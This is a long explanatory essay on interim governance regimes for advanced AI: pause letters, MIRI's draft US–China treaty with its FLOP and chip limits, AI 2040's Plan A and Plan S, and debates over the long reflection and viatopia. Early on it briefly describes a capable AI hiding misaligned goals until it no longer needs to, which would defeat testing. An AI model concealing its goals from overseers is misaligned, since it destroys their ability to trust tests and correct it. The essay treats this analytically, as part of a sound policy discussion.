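# Interim regimes for advanced AI: pauses, slowdowns and other stages meant to hold until a lasting arrangement

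## What is an interim regime for advanced AI?

An interim regime for advanced AI is an arrangement for governing the most capable AI systems. Its designers expect it to last for years or decades and then be replaced. It may be a *halt*, which stops the development of more capable general AI, or a *slowdown*, which lets capability rise at a limited and monitored pace, sometimes only up to a chosen level for the time being. These plans share the premise that nobody yet knows how humanity should live with machines far more capable than itself, and that delaying is better than guessing.

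A *final arrangement* would be a long-run state of society that is expected to last indefinitely. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes the two by comparing an interim regime to a waystation. Adventurers lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up but still know that they should climb to higher ground. Similarly, the designers of an interim regime can argue for it without agreeing on the final arrangement.

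A transition that nobody steers is also temporary, so it is easy to confuse with an interim regime, but nobody has chosen when it will end or what will replace it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes one version, "Light-Touch", in which private companies develop AI much as they do now and governments mostly leave them to it. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how this situation could last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to armies and economies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours a halt, so they are not neutral, but their observation is hard to dispute.

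The line between an interim regime and a final arrangement is less clear than the definitions suggest. *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommends a slowdown called Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview they published with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, write that the plan lets its pause continue indefinitely if the main technical problem stays unsolved. If a regime can end only when a test is passed, and nobody manages to pass it, the regime becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should. *Lock-in* is the usual word for a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to change.

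### The basic concepts

*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at human level across all cognitive domains. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect AGI to come first. Some designers of interim regimes want to stop AI development between the two, with AI as good as top experts but no better.

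An *intelligence explosion* is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. A better system does better research, which yields a still better system, and each round may take less time than the one before. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite forecasters whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Kokotajlo's median, as Rodriguez and Cox report it, is the end of 2028. Laws and treaties take longer than months to write, so most interim regimes are meant to take effect before the loop starts.

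*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An automated training process sets the system's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and Scher and colleagues stress that no one can adjust them by hand to install a particular goal. Kokotajlo adds that a capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to, so passing a test would be little evidence of alignment. The case for buying time rests mostly on the belief that alignment is hard and that the present pace of AI development leaves too little time to solve it.

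*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. One *FLOP* is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a four followed by 24 zeros). OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵, and by 2025 there were about 30 such models, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Scher proposal. Compute attracts regulators because it is physical and there are few suppliers to watch. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines for doing so.

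A fixed limit on operations allows more capability over time because of *algorithmic progress*, improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability fall to a third every year. If a capability takes *C* operations today, it takes *C*/3ᵗ after *t* years, so one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need 10²² a little over four years from now. The decline is also uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. A limit on compute therefore only indirectly limits what worries people, the *capability ceiling*, which is the highest level of AI capability that a regime allows at a given time.

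### Four questions to ask of any regime

A proposal for advanced AI is an interim regime only if it specifies what it restricts, who enforces the restrictions, what the time is for, and what ends the regime.

A well-known proposal for an interim regime is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 30,000 people eventually signed. Published in March 2023, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want to ban all AI research or products already on the market. The laboratories were to enforce the pause themselves, publicly and verifiably, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories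 and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, while developers helped policymakers set up regulators, audits and a system for tracking large pools of compute.

The letter answers the question of purpose fairly fully, but its answers to the other three are thin. "More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to apply before a model exists, since developers learn how capable a system is largely by training it. Later proposals mostly set the threshold in FLOP, which can be estimated beforehand. Nobody had the job of checking compliance. The signatories wrote that powerful AI should wait until people were confident of its effects, but the pause they requested had a fixed end date, so a laboratory that stopped for six months and then resumed would have met the request whether or not any protocols were in place.

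The answers also constrain one another. If the time is for alignment research, the test for ending the regime has to measure alignment, whereas laboratory results can't settle when to end a regime meant for winning public consent. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of late 2025, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts and more than 134,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The choice of restriction also determines much about enforcement. Inspectors can check limits on compute by visiting data centres, but enforcing a ban on certain research, which Scher and colleagues also want, means keeping track of what researchers work on.

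### Three meanings of "stable"

Almost everyone who argues about interim regimes calls some stable and others unstable, but they use "stable" in at least three different senses.

A regime can be stable because no party would do better by leaving, given what the others will do. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and it does not require trust. Barnett and Scher describe an example that does not require a treaty either, a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which states hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. A state that sped up alone would expect to lose its data centres, so it has no reason to try. This works only while rivals can see the project and reach it, and Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone can count on either.

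Others mean that the regime survives shocks, such as a war, a change of government, or an accident that alters what the parties want. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, held for decades, but a dispute about something other than warheads undid the last one. As Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026.

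The third meaning is that the regime does not drift into something else. A halt can gradually become a slowdown even if everyone obeys the rules. Suppose that governments cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and never change the limit. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after four years the cap permits a model that would have needed about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, 81 times the limit.

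Remedies for one kind of instability can be useless against another. Inspections and penalties discourage signatories from leaving but do nothing about drift. To deal with drift, MIRI proposes letting a technical body revise the thresholds and holding a review conference every three years, but these measures wouldn't help much if the two main signatories went to war. One kind of instability can also cause another. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement asked what would hold a US–China deal together once both governments knew of an algorithm so efficient that either could run superintelligence in secret. In that case, drift in the form of better algorithms would have removed the reason to stay in the deal.

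It helps to know which sense of "stable" an author has in mind. *AI 2040*, in a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, advises readers to prefer a complete stop "insofar as you think the deal is stable". It doubts the deal's stability mostly because treaties do not last forever, and it would rather have a race to superintelligence resume early under good conditions than late in the middle of chaos. Someone who thinks an AI treaty could outlast START, but worries about algorithms that need little compute, doubts the deal's stability for a different reason.

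### From grand strategy to draft treaties

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea an early and influential form in *The Precipice* (2020). In his plan, quoted in the essay *What is existential security*, humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of ruin is low and stays low, then undertakes a "long reflection" on what to do with the future, and only then fulfills its potential. The first two stages are the interim. Ord was writing a grand strategy for every threat to humanity's long-term prospects, not rules for AI laboratories. MacAskill has since included the long reflection in a broader concept, viatopia, which covers any intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future.

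The 2023 letter narrowed this to one technology and six months. The six months ended on 22 September 2023 without a pause. By then the organisers had moved on to calling for regulation (Future of Life Institute, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023), and developers went on to train dozens of models at GPT-4's scale or above. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) kept the GPT-4 ceiling but replaced the deadline with a condition that the pause would hold until people knew how to build stronger systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A pause on those terms could last decades rather than months.

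Multi-year designs soon followed. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher argued for a halt that might need decades of research before it could end, and that November Scher and colleagues published the full text of a treaty to bring one about. *AI 2040* appeared in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its premise is that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* also sketches a complete stop, Plan S, as a serious alternative.

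No government backs any of these. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20 per cent. The table below therefore lists designs, plus one situation, the threat of sabotage, which Barnett and Scher describe but do not recommend.

| Proposal | Capability ceiling | Enforcer | Intended length | Exit condition |
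|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 (Future of Life Institute) | GPT-4 | The laboratories; governments if they do not act quickly | At least six months | None beyond the date |
| PauseAI proposal, 2024 | GPT-4 | Individual countries first, then a global pause | Open-ended | People know how to build stronger AI safely and keep it under democratic control |
| Threat of Sabotage, 2025 (Barnett and Scher) | Whatever rival states will tolerate | Rival states, by threat or attack | Unspecified | None; ideally a verified agreement takes over |
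| *Statement on Superintelligence*, late 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Anything short of superintelligence | Unspecified | Open-ended | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Draft treaty, 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, plus limits on research | A US–China council with a technical body | Potentially decades | Left open; suggestions include a years-long record of solved alignment problems and a globally monitored project |
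| Plan A, 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Rises in steps, then stops at top-expert level in the mid-2030s | Each country regulates its own companies; the others verify | About a decade, longer if alignment is unsolved | Very high confidence that AI systems are aligned |
| Plan S, 2026 (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*) | The frontier at the time of the deal | The parties to a US–China deal | Several years or more | The world has planned a safe and broadly beneficial way forward |

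## What is the interim period supposed to achieve?

The narrow aim of an interim regime is to provide time to solve alignment. Plan A fits this aim, since it would end with confidence that AI systems are aligned. The wide aim is to provide time to decide what goals a superintelligence should have and, more generally, what kind of future people want. Plan S, which would end with an agreed way forward for the world, fits this wider aim.

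*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces interviews from 2018 in which MacAskill already separated these problems. He imagined a world where engineers had solved what he called the control problem and obedient AI systems ran the economy. People would still not know where society ought to go, and he thought it reckless to tell the machines to work out what was right and then do it. A regime with only the narrow aim could end in five years if alignment research went well, but someone with the wide aim might think that an aligned superintelligence had then arrived too soon.

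The computer scientist Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, complains that the phrase "AI pause" leaves out how long the pause should last and what it is for. One commenter replied that advocates deliberately leave the purpose open, because people with rival theories of the solution all need time to work on them. That helps to build a coalition, but its members find out only later that they wanted different things from the pause.

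### Existential security and the long reflection

Ord's *The Precipice* contains the best-known version of the wide aim. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. Existential security, the first stage of his plan, requires this risk to stay low as well as to become low, and the arithmetic he gives, which *What is existential security* reproduces, explains why. If humanity cut the risk to 1 per cent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. Suppose instead that each century's risk were a tenth smaller than the last. The risks would run 1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on, a series that never adds up to more than 10 per cent. The chance of surviving every century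 would be

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

Ord therefore wants humanity to keep to a risk budget for its entire future. An interim regime for AI would help with this but would not be enough, because it would be temporary and would do little about nuclear war.

In this plan, only the safeguards come before the long reflection, which takes up the question of which future is best. Ord does not assume that this question has a single answer. In passages that *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes, he hopes for the true answer, if moral questions have one, and otherwise for the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reason cannot resolve some disputes, he would settle for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. A note considers deals that would divide the galaxies among rival worldviews.

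Ord would let people act before the reflection is complete, provided they are confident of the broad shape of their goal before each bold step that might be irreversible. He suggests minimising lock-in as a guiding principle, but notes that a permanent commitment to avoid catastrophe is itself a kind of lock-in. He therefore suggests treating the commitment like a constitution, which later generations can amend, though only with great difficulty.

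The book's guess for the length is "centuries (or more)", with ordinary life and most kinds of progress carrying on, much as they did during the Renaissance. In a 2026 reply to Dai under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord put the ideal at thousands of years. He had calculated an upper limit of millions of years, after which the delay would start to forfeit an appreciable fraction of the future. In 2018, MacAskill pictured perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he compared to the few minutes a person might spend choosing a career. The draft AI treaties provide for decades, so even one that worked perfectly could cover only the beginning of a reflection this long.

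It also matters whether the reflection comes before or after superintelligence. Ord wrote in 2026 that he had always pictured it coming before, and that he thinks MacAskill did too. The claim about MacAskill is hard to reconcile with the 2018 interviews, where the reflection starts after people have solved the control problem and have vastly more intelligence available. Ord's version of the long reflection is a reason to delay superintelligence for centuries, while the version in those interviews is a reason to solve alignment and then avoid committing the resulting power to any one vision.

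### Viatopia

MacAskill's newer concept, viatopia, belongs more clearly to the period after superintelligence. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the Forethought newsletter edition of his essay, defines a viatopia in its notes as a society whose future has an expected value at least half that of a best feasible outcome, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

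A society with a 60 per cent chance of *V** and a 40 per cent chance of extinction, counted as zero, scores 0.6*V** and meets the threshold, although Ord would call its position desperate. A perfectly safe society that is certain to drift into a future worth a third of *V** does not meet it. MacAskill wants the concept to serve people with many moral views, so he counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome. Someone who thinks that a future cannot be near-best if a dictator seized power to bring it about can therefore still use the definition. For people who reject numerical value altogether, he instead requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

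MacAskill defends the waystation against two alternatives. The first is utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it. He thinks its record is bad even leaving aside the atrocities committed in its name, because each generation's ideal has looked abhorrent to its descendants, and he sees no reason why ours should do better. The second is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill has more sympathy for this, but he expects the transition to superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. Society would have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. Solving the most urgent problem first does not settle that choice, and it may favour quick wins that do great harm later.

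He proposes instead to start from John Rawls's primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want. For a whole society, the equivalents might be material abundance, scientific and technological capability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction: keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, arranging debate so that better arguments win over time, making decisions in ways that help people get what they value, and making these structures hard to overturn.

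MacAskill calls the list provisional. Someone solving problems one by one would also want nearly everything on it. The list is weakest when the goods on it conflict, as abundance and caution do in his own example, because it includes no weights. He finds piecemeal engineering weak in the same situation. The list does give decision-makers a test for each choice, which is whether it leaves society better able to correct its course. For irreversible choices, that is more useful than asking which problem is nearest.

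### Hanson's objection and the replies

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argues that many small local choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within a few decades to changes that society would find extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government". People living under this regime would grow used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent it from ending, perhaps forever.

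Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, expects that authoritarian institutions would have to stop individuals and groups from acting in their own rational self-interest, ending much ordinary competition. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker also argues that Ord's order of events is circular, because eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government, and whether to create one is the kind of momentous decision that the reflection is supposed to consider. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. If moral views improve partly because people try different ways of living and see what happens, a society that forbids such experiments loses the evidence they would provide.

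In his 2026 exchange with Dai, Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a straw man. He says that he and MacAskill wanted to rule out only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until the reflection was over, not all new technology. *The Precipice* asks for the bare minimum of binding international constraints needed to stop one or two countries from jeopardising everyone's future, and it warns that a politically uniform world state could increase existential risk. Ord is right on the main point. Hanson quotes him at length, but none of the quoted passages calls for a society that allows only the changes needed for philosophical discussion.

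But the reply leaves some worries unanswered. Ord includes genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to adopt new biological forms among the steps that call for prior confidence. Individuals and clinics all over the world could take those steps, and restraining them would need much closer supervision than restraining the few organisations able to build a superintelligence. A ban on radical technologies also wouldn't stop the slow accumulation of small choices that Hanson begins with. Ord seems willing to accept that. He describes the moral progress of the past three thousand years as messy and is wary of putting it under any formal structure. MacAskill can answer the worry about variety with Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", which he counts as a possible viatopia. In it, many communities pursue different visions, and people are free to leave any of them.

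Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to think about especially important actions. This concession matters more for AI than anything in Ord's reply, because a halt on frontier AI lasting some decades fits that description. Hanson's argument is strong against pursuing the wide aim for centuries by controlling society at large, but much weaker against a regime that restricts one technology. Even there, an authority strong enough to enforce the rules might make itself permanent.

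### Should humans or AIs do the reflecting?

Dai wants humans to do it, although he thinks they have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without realising it, compete for status, and fall for flattery and plausible arguments. He lists these flaws because he expects them to be hard to fix even with AI assistance. Still, he sees hope in the progress that humans have somehow made on them over a very long time, which might continue if nothing derails it. Ord agrees with most of this and regards such self-correction as part of the long reflection. But Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until the correction has largely finished, because flawed people may end it early out of overconfidence. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first, and he expects later traps to approach slowly enough for people to learn about them.

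*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), by a blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, makes the opposite case, that humanity should pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. The same blogger's *For A Deep Reflection* adds that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. If people had settled space a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and settlers today might take factory farming. Humans are unlikely to be the best possible judges of such matters, so on this view it is worth waiting for better ones, and the wait need not be long.

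Anyone who prefers human reflection during a pause has to believe that governments can sustain the pause for as long as the reflection takes, and that people left to themselves tend to improve morally. A commenter on Dai's post doubts the second belief, pointing to the treatment of animals and suggesting that wealth and publicity have made decent behaviour easier and better rewarded while people's motives have hardly changed. *Reading List Preview* raises the related difficulty that nobody can tell moral progress from mere moral change without some prior knowledge of what better morals look like.

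A handover requires a demanding kind of alignment, because the system is supposed to revise its own values and people must be able to trust the revisions. It also requires that philosophical skill comes with general capability or that developers can train it, and that humans can recognise it. I think the last of these is the crux. A mathematician can check a proof against fixed rules, but the final check on a moral argument is human judgement, which Dai distrusts. People can sometimes recognise a good argument they could never have invented, so testing an AI philosopher may be easier than doing its work. Testing gets harder as the conclusions get stranger, and Bentham's Bulldog expects many of the best uses of the future to be weird and counterintuitive.

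In 2018 MacAskill suggested a middle position, in which AI systems would produce the arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people kept the judgement about right and wrong or gave it up gradually over a very long period. A commenter on Dai's post sees a danger even in this arrangement, because moral ideas have improved by passing through many people with different blind spots, and a few prolific AI systems that think alike could come to dominate the exchange. Companies may also settle how much judgement to hand to AI systems before anyone has debated it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, MacAskill described AI decision-makers taking over growing shares of society, with a handful of companies determining their discretion.

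### Is a pause also the best answer to what alignment leaves unsolved?

An aligned system can still serve a terrorist or a dictator. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* lists eight problems that alignment would leave unsolved, including misuse, AI-enabled coups and concentrated power, gradual human disempowerment, mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems, and moral error. It argues that society cannot leave them for a superintelligence to solve. If the system's values are fixed, its makers must already have got the moral philosophy right. If it is *corrigible*, so that it obeys its controllers and lets them change its goals, the first people to control it could take over the world, and wide access would arm everyone else. The paper argues that a pause would give society time to work on all eight problems together.

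A pause that improves the odds of solving all eight problems can help more than solving one of them for certain. Suppose that a good future requires solving all eight, that the problems are independent, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being solved. The chance of solving them all is then 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Solving one for certain would raise that to 48 per cent, while a pause that lifted every problem's chance to 95 per cent would raise it to 66 per cent.

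The calculation assumes that time improves every chance, which is more plausible for some problems than for others. *Wei Dai's Shortform* makes a good case that time would help with AI welfare, which may depend on understanding consciousness, a very hard philosophical problem. Dai thinks that one or more of the risks other than AI takeover will probably remain too high without a pause of several decades. A capability ceiling prevents misuse by keeping dangerous systems out of everyone's hands, but the problem returns when the ceiling rises unless people have built defences in the meantime. Research may not help at all with concentrated power. One commenter on the pause essay argues that, once alignment is solved, people will still struggle over whose values the AI is given. The essay's author answers that power-hungry people would win that struggle, so it is better not to build the AI. This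 is a reason to delay, but delay has a lasting benefit only if politics becomes fairer during the pause, and the people enforcing the pause would hold unusual power.

Another commenter argues that an AI could refuse to help with power grabs yet accept changes to its values through a legitimate process that several parties must approve. Developers would then not have to choose between fixed values and obedience to whoever is in control. If engineers could build such an AI, society might deal with many of these problems after superintelligence arrived. The author doubts that anyone knows how to build it, and fears that an attempt that almost succeeded would make a bad rule permanent. The commenter would still pause, or at least slow down considerably.

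The claim that a pause would help with many of these problems is well supported, but the claim that it would be "best" is not. The essay concedes that campaigning for a pause may not be the most cost-effective response, given how hard a global pause would be to achieve. Supporters of a pause also disagree about when it should begin. One would wait until AI can greatly speed up work on the remaining problems, which favours slowing development and then stopping at a fairly high level of capability. If Dai is right that people cannot yet tell good philosophy from bad, much of the AI's help would be untrustworthy, and there would be less reason to wait.

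## How would a full halt work?

The treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted in November 2025 is meant to take effect before a dangerous model exists, without waiting for AI that can help with the remaining problems. Nobody can reliably predict when a new model will turn out to be dangerous. Once a dangerous one exists, governments have to control what people run as well as what they train, and controlling what people run is much harder. A 2026 conference version presents the treaty as a way to put the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* into practice.

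The coalition starts with the United States and China because neither could stop AI development alone. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months, by the team's estimate. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need only a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might later join, and would try to bring nearly every country into the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, approve training runs and define forbidden research.

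The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. This protects both governments, but it also leaves the limits unchanged whenever the two disagree. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Better methods make any fixed limit looser every year, so a government would weaken the halt merely by vetoing new limits.

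### The limits on training and chips

Three of the four numbers in the draft are counts of the operations in a training run. The fourth is a quantity of chips, measured in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Sixteen H100-equivalents are any set of chips that can do as much arithmetic per second as sixteen H100s.

| Limit in the draft treaty | At or below the limit | Above the limit |
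|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP in a training run | No report and no approval | Developers report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Allowed, with approval above 10²² | Banned |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run | Allowed, with approval above 10²² | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one fast network | The owner may keep them anywhere | The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

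The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). This leaves some margin for better methods. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but these are hard to know before training. They set the lowest limit at 10²² FLOP because models trained with that much computation had so far looked harmless and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach it by accident.

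The limit of 10²³ FLOP deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to stop people from building much stronger models from them, so the draft caps any further training of models from before the agreement at a tenth of the general limit.

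Suppose a university wants to train a new language model from scratch with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 30 times the lowest limit and a bit under a third of the highest, so the run is legal but needs approval. The university plans to use 256 H100s. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP, so 256 would finish the run in about two weeks. The chips must sit in a declared facility because there are far more than 16 of them. Before starting, the university gives the technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both must agree in writing. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

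If the university instead wanted to use the same 3 × 10²³ FLOP to improve a model it had downloaded, the treaty would forbid the run. The university could legally use only a third of that computation, and would still need approval.

The limit on chips makes large violations slow but can't prevent small ones. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and their owner would not have to register them. They could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks and the university's 3 × 10²³ in about seven months. Either run would break the rules without approval, but no inspector would be on site to notice. Reaching 10²⁴ would take two years, which the team considers impractical enough. It expects that what 16 chips can do in a realistic time is probably safe, and it would let the technical body lower the limit, for example to eight, if that turned out to be wrong.

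### Registering and consolidating the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would have to find every cluster above the limit, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. The owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

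Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onwards, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production, so that no country could build up a stock, leave the agreement and race ahead. Countries outside the agreement would normally be refused chips and the machines for making them. Even among members, the machines would be under tighter control than the chips, because chips wear out in a few years, whereas a country that joined, built factories and then left could go on making chips for a long time.

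Scher and colleagues describe two ways to phase in this burden. The whole agreement could grow out of smaller ones, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures that governments might accept before they are willing to halt anything. Arms control has usually developed this way. Chips could also be consolidated in stages, with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. Staging would help inspectors, since large sites are easy to find and a cluster of under 100 chips may be quite hard to locate. It would also give a government that wanted to cheat more time to hide its chips.

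Gradual adoption conflicts with the reason for halting early. If training continues while governments build trust, there will be more chips and stronger models by the time the full treaty takes effect. The treaty's lighter rules for running models are based on a judgement from August 2025 that it was not obvious existing systems could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Negotiators would have to reassess this for the models that existed when they signed.

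### The restrictions on research

The draft also restricts research, because AI would still advance through better methods if a halt limited only computation. The restrictions cover ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would sort such work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which members may not fund, publish or teach. The restrictions could extend to approaches other than today's machine learning if one looked likely to lead to superintelligence.

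The number of people affected depends on which research the technical body restricts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments would track former AI researchers through interviews and employment records, and could pay some of them to do other work. The team cites the precedent of a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

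The legal precedent for banning AI research is unsettled. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A 1979 case might have settled whether this is constitutional, but the government dropped it. An AI research ban would raise the same question for a far larger field, and much of that field's knowledge is already public.

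Forbidden research is also hard to separate from the research the halt is meant to protect. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one of the scenario's writers says that it is probably impossible to solve alignment without also improving AI methods. Someone who discovers why a model pursues the wrong goal may also have discovered how to train a better model. If the technical body bans such work, the halt loses much of its purpose, but if it allows the work, capabilities gradually increase.

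Secrecy also has drawbacks. When a commenter in the same discussion asked for penalties on sharing AI discoveries, an *AI 2040* writer answered that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' safety claims, but was open to them if the political will appeared and someone found a way to reduce the harm. MIRI's team also calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defends it here as unavoidable. That seems right if algorithms keep improving at anything like their past rate. In that case, the treaty needs the research ban even though it is the hardest part to enforce.

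### What people would keep, and what they would lose

People could keep using existing AI. A data centre could run the current version of ChatGPT as long as inspectors could tell that it was not training something new. Otherwise it would have to switch the chips off. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. For self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, the technical body could even permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Only members would be allowed to run large numbers of AI chips, which would give other countries a reason to join.

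Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and that the United States would give up its technological lead. AI companies and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over data centres and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Readers who think the chance is far smaller, or who doubt that a halt would reduce it much, could reject the treaty even if they thought it well designed.

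The halt's possible length adds to these costs. Scher and colleagues plan for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is and a proposed solution would be hard to trust. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Leaders could end a long halt early if the work goes well, but to extend a short one they would have to reopen negotiations just as the limits expired, with companies ready to start training. Solving the problems that alignment leaves open would also take years.

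One objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself, in which case a short pause might be enough. The team replies that AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, while AI strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Developers would also have to trust the early systems' work, or find a way to get useful work out of systems they did not trust. These problems make the shortcut risky, but the team itself says it might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. Supporters of a slowdown are more hopeful about finding a level of capability that is both useful and controllable.

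### A Narrow Path and Plan S

The campaign group ControlAI published an earlier design, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. The first of its three phases aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would begin by setting up their own regulators and passing laws that banned, among other things, AI systems that improve other AI systems. The second phase would build international institutions strong enough to keep these measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. People would develop transformative AI only in the third phase, using a much better science of how to control it.

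MIRI's team, by contrast, wants international limits from the outset, because other countries would soon catch up with one that stopped alone. It does not specify how long the halt should last. A fixed period of 20 years is easier for governments and companies to plan around, and perhaps for voters to accept. But if the 20 years ended and nobody had solved alignment, governments would have to decide what to do next, probably under pressure to resume.

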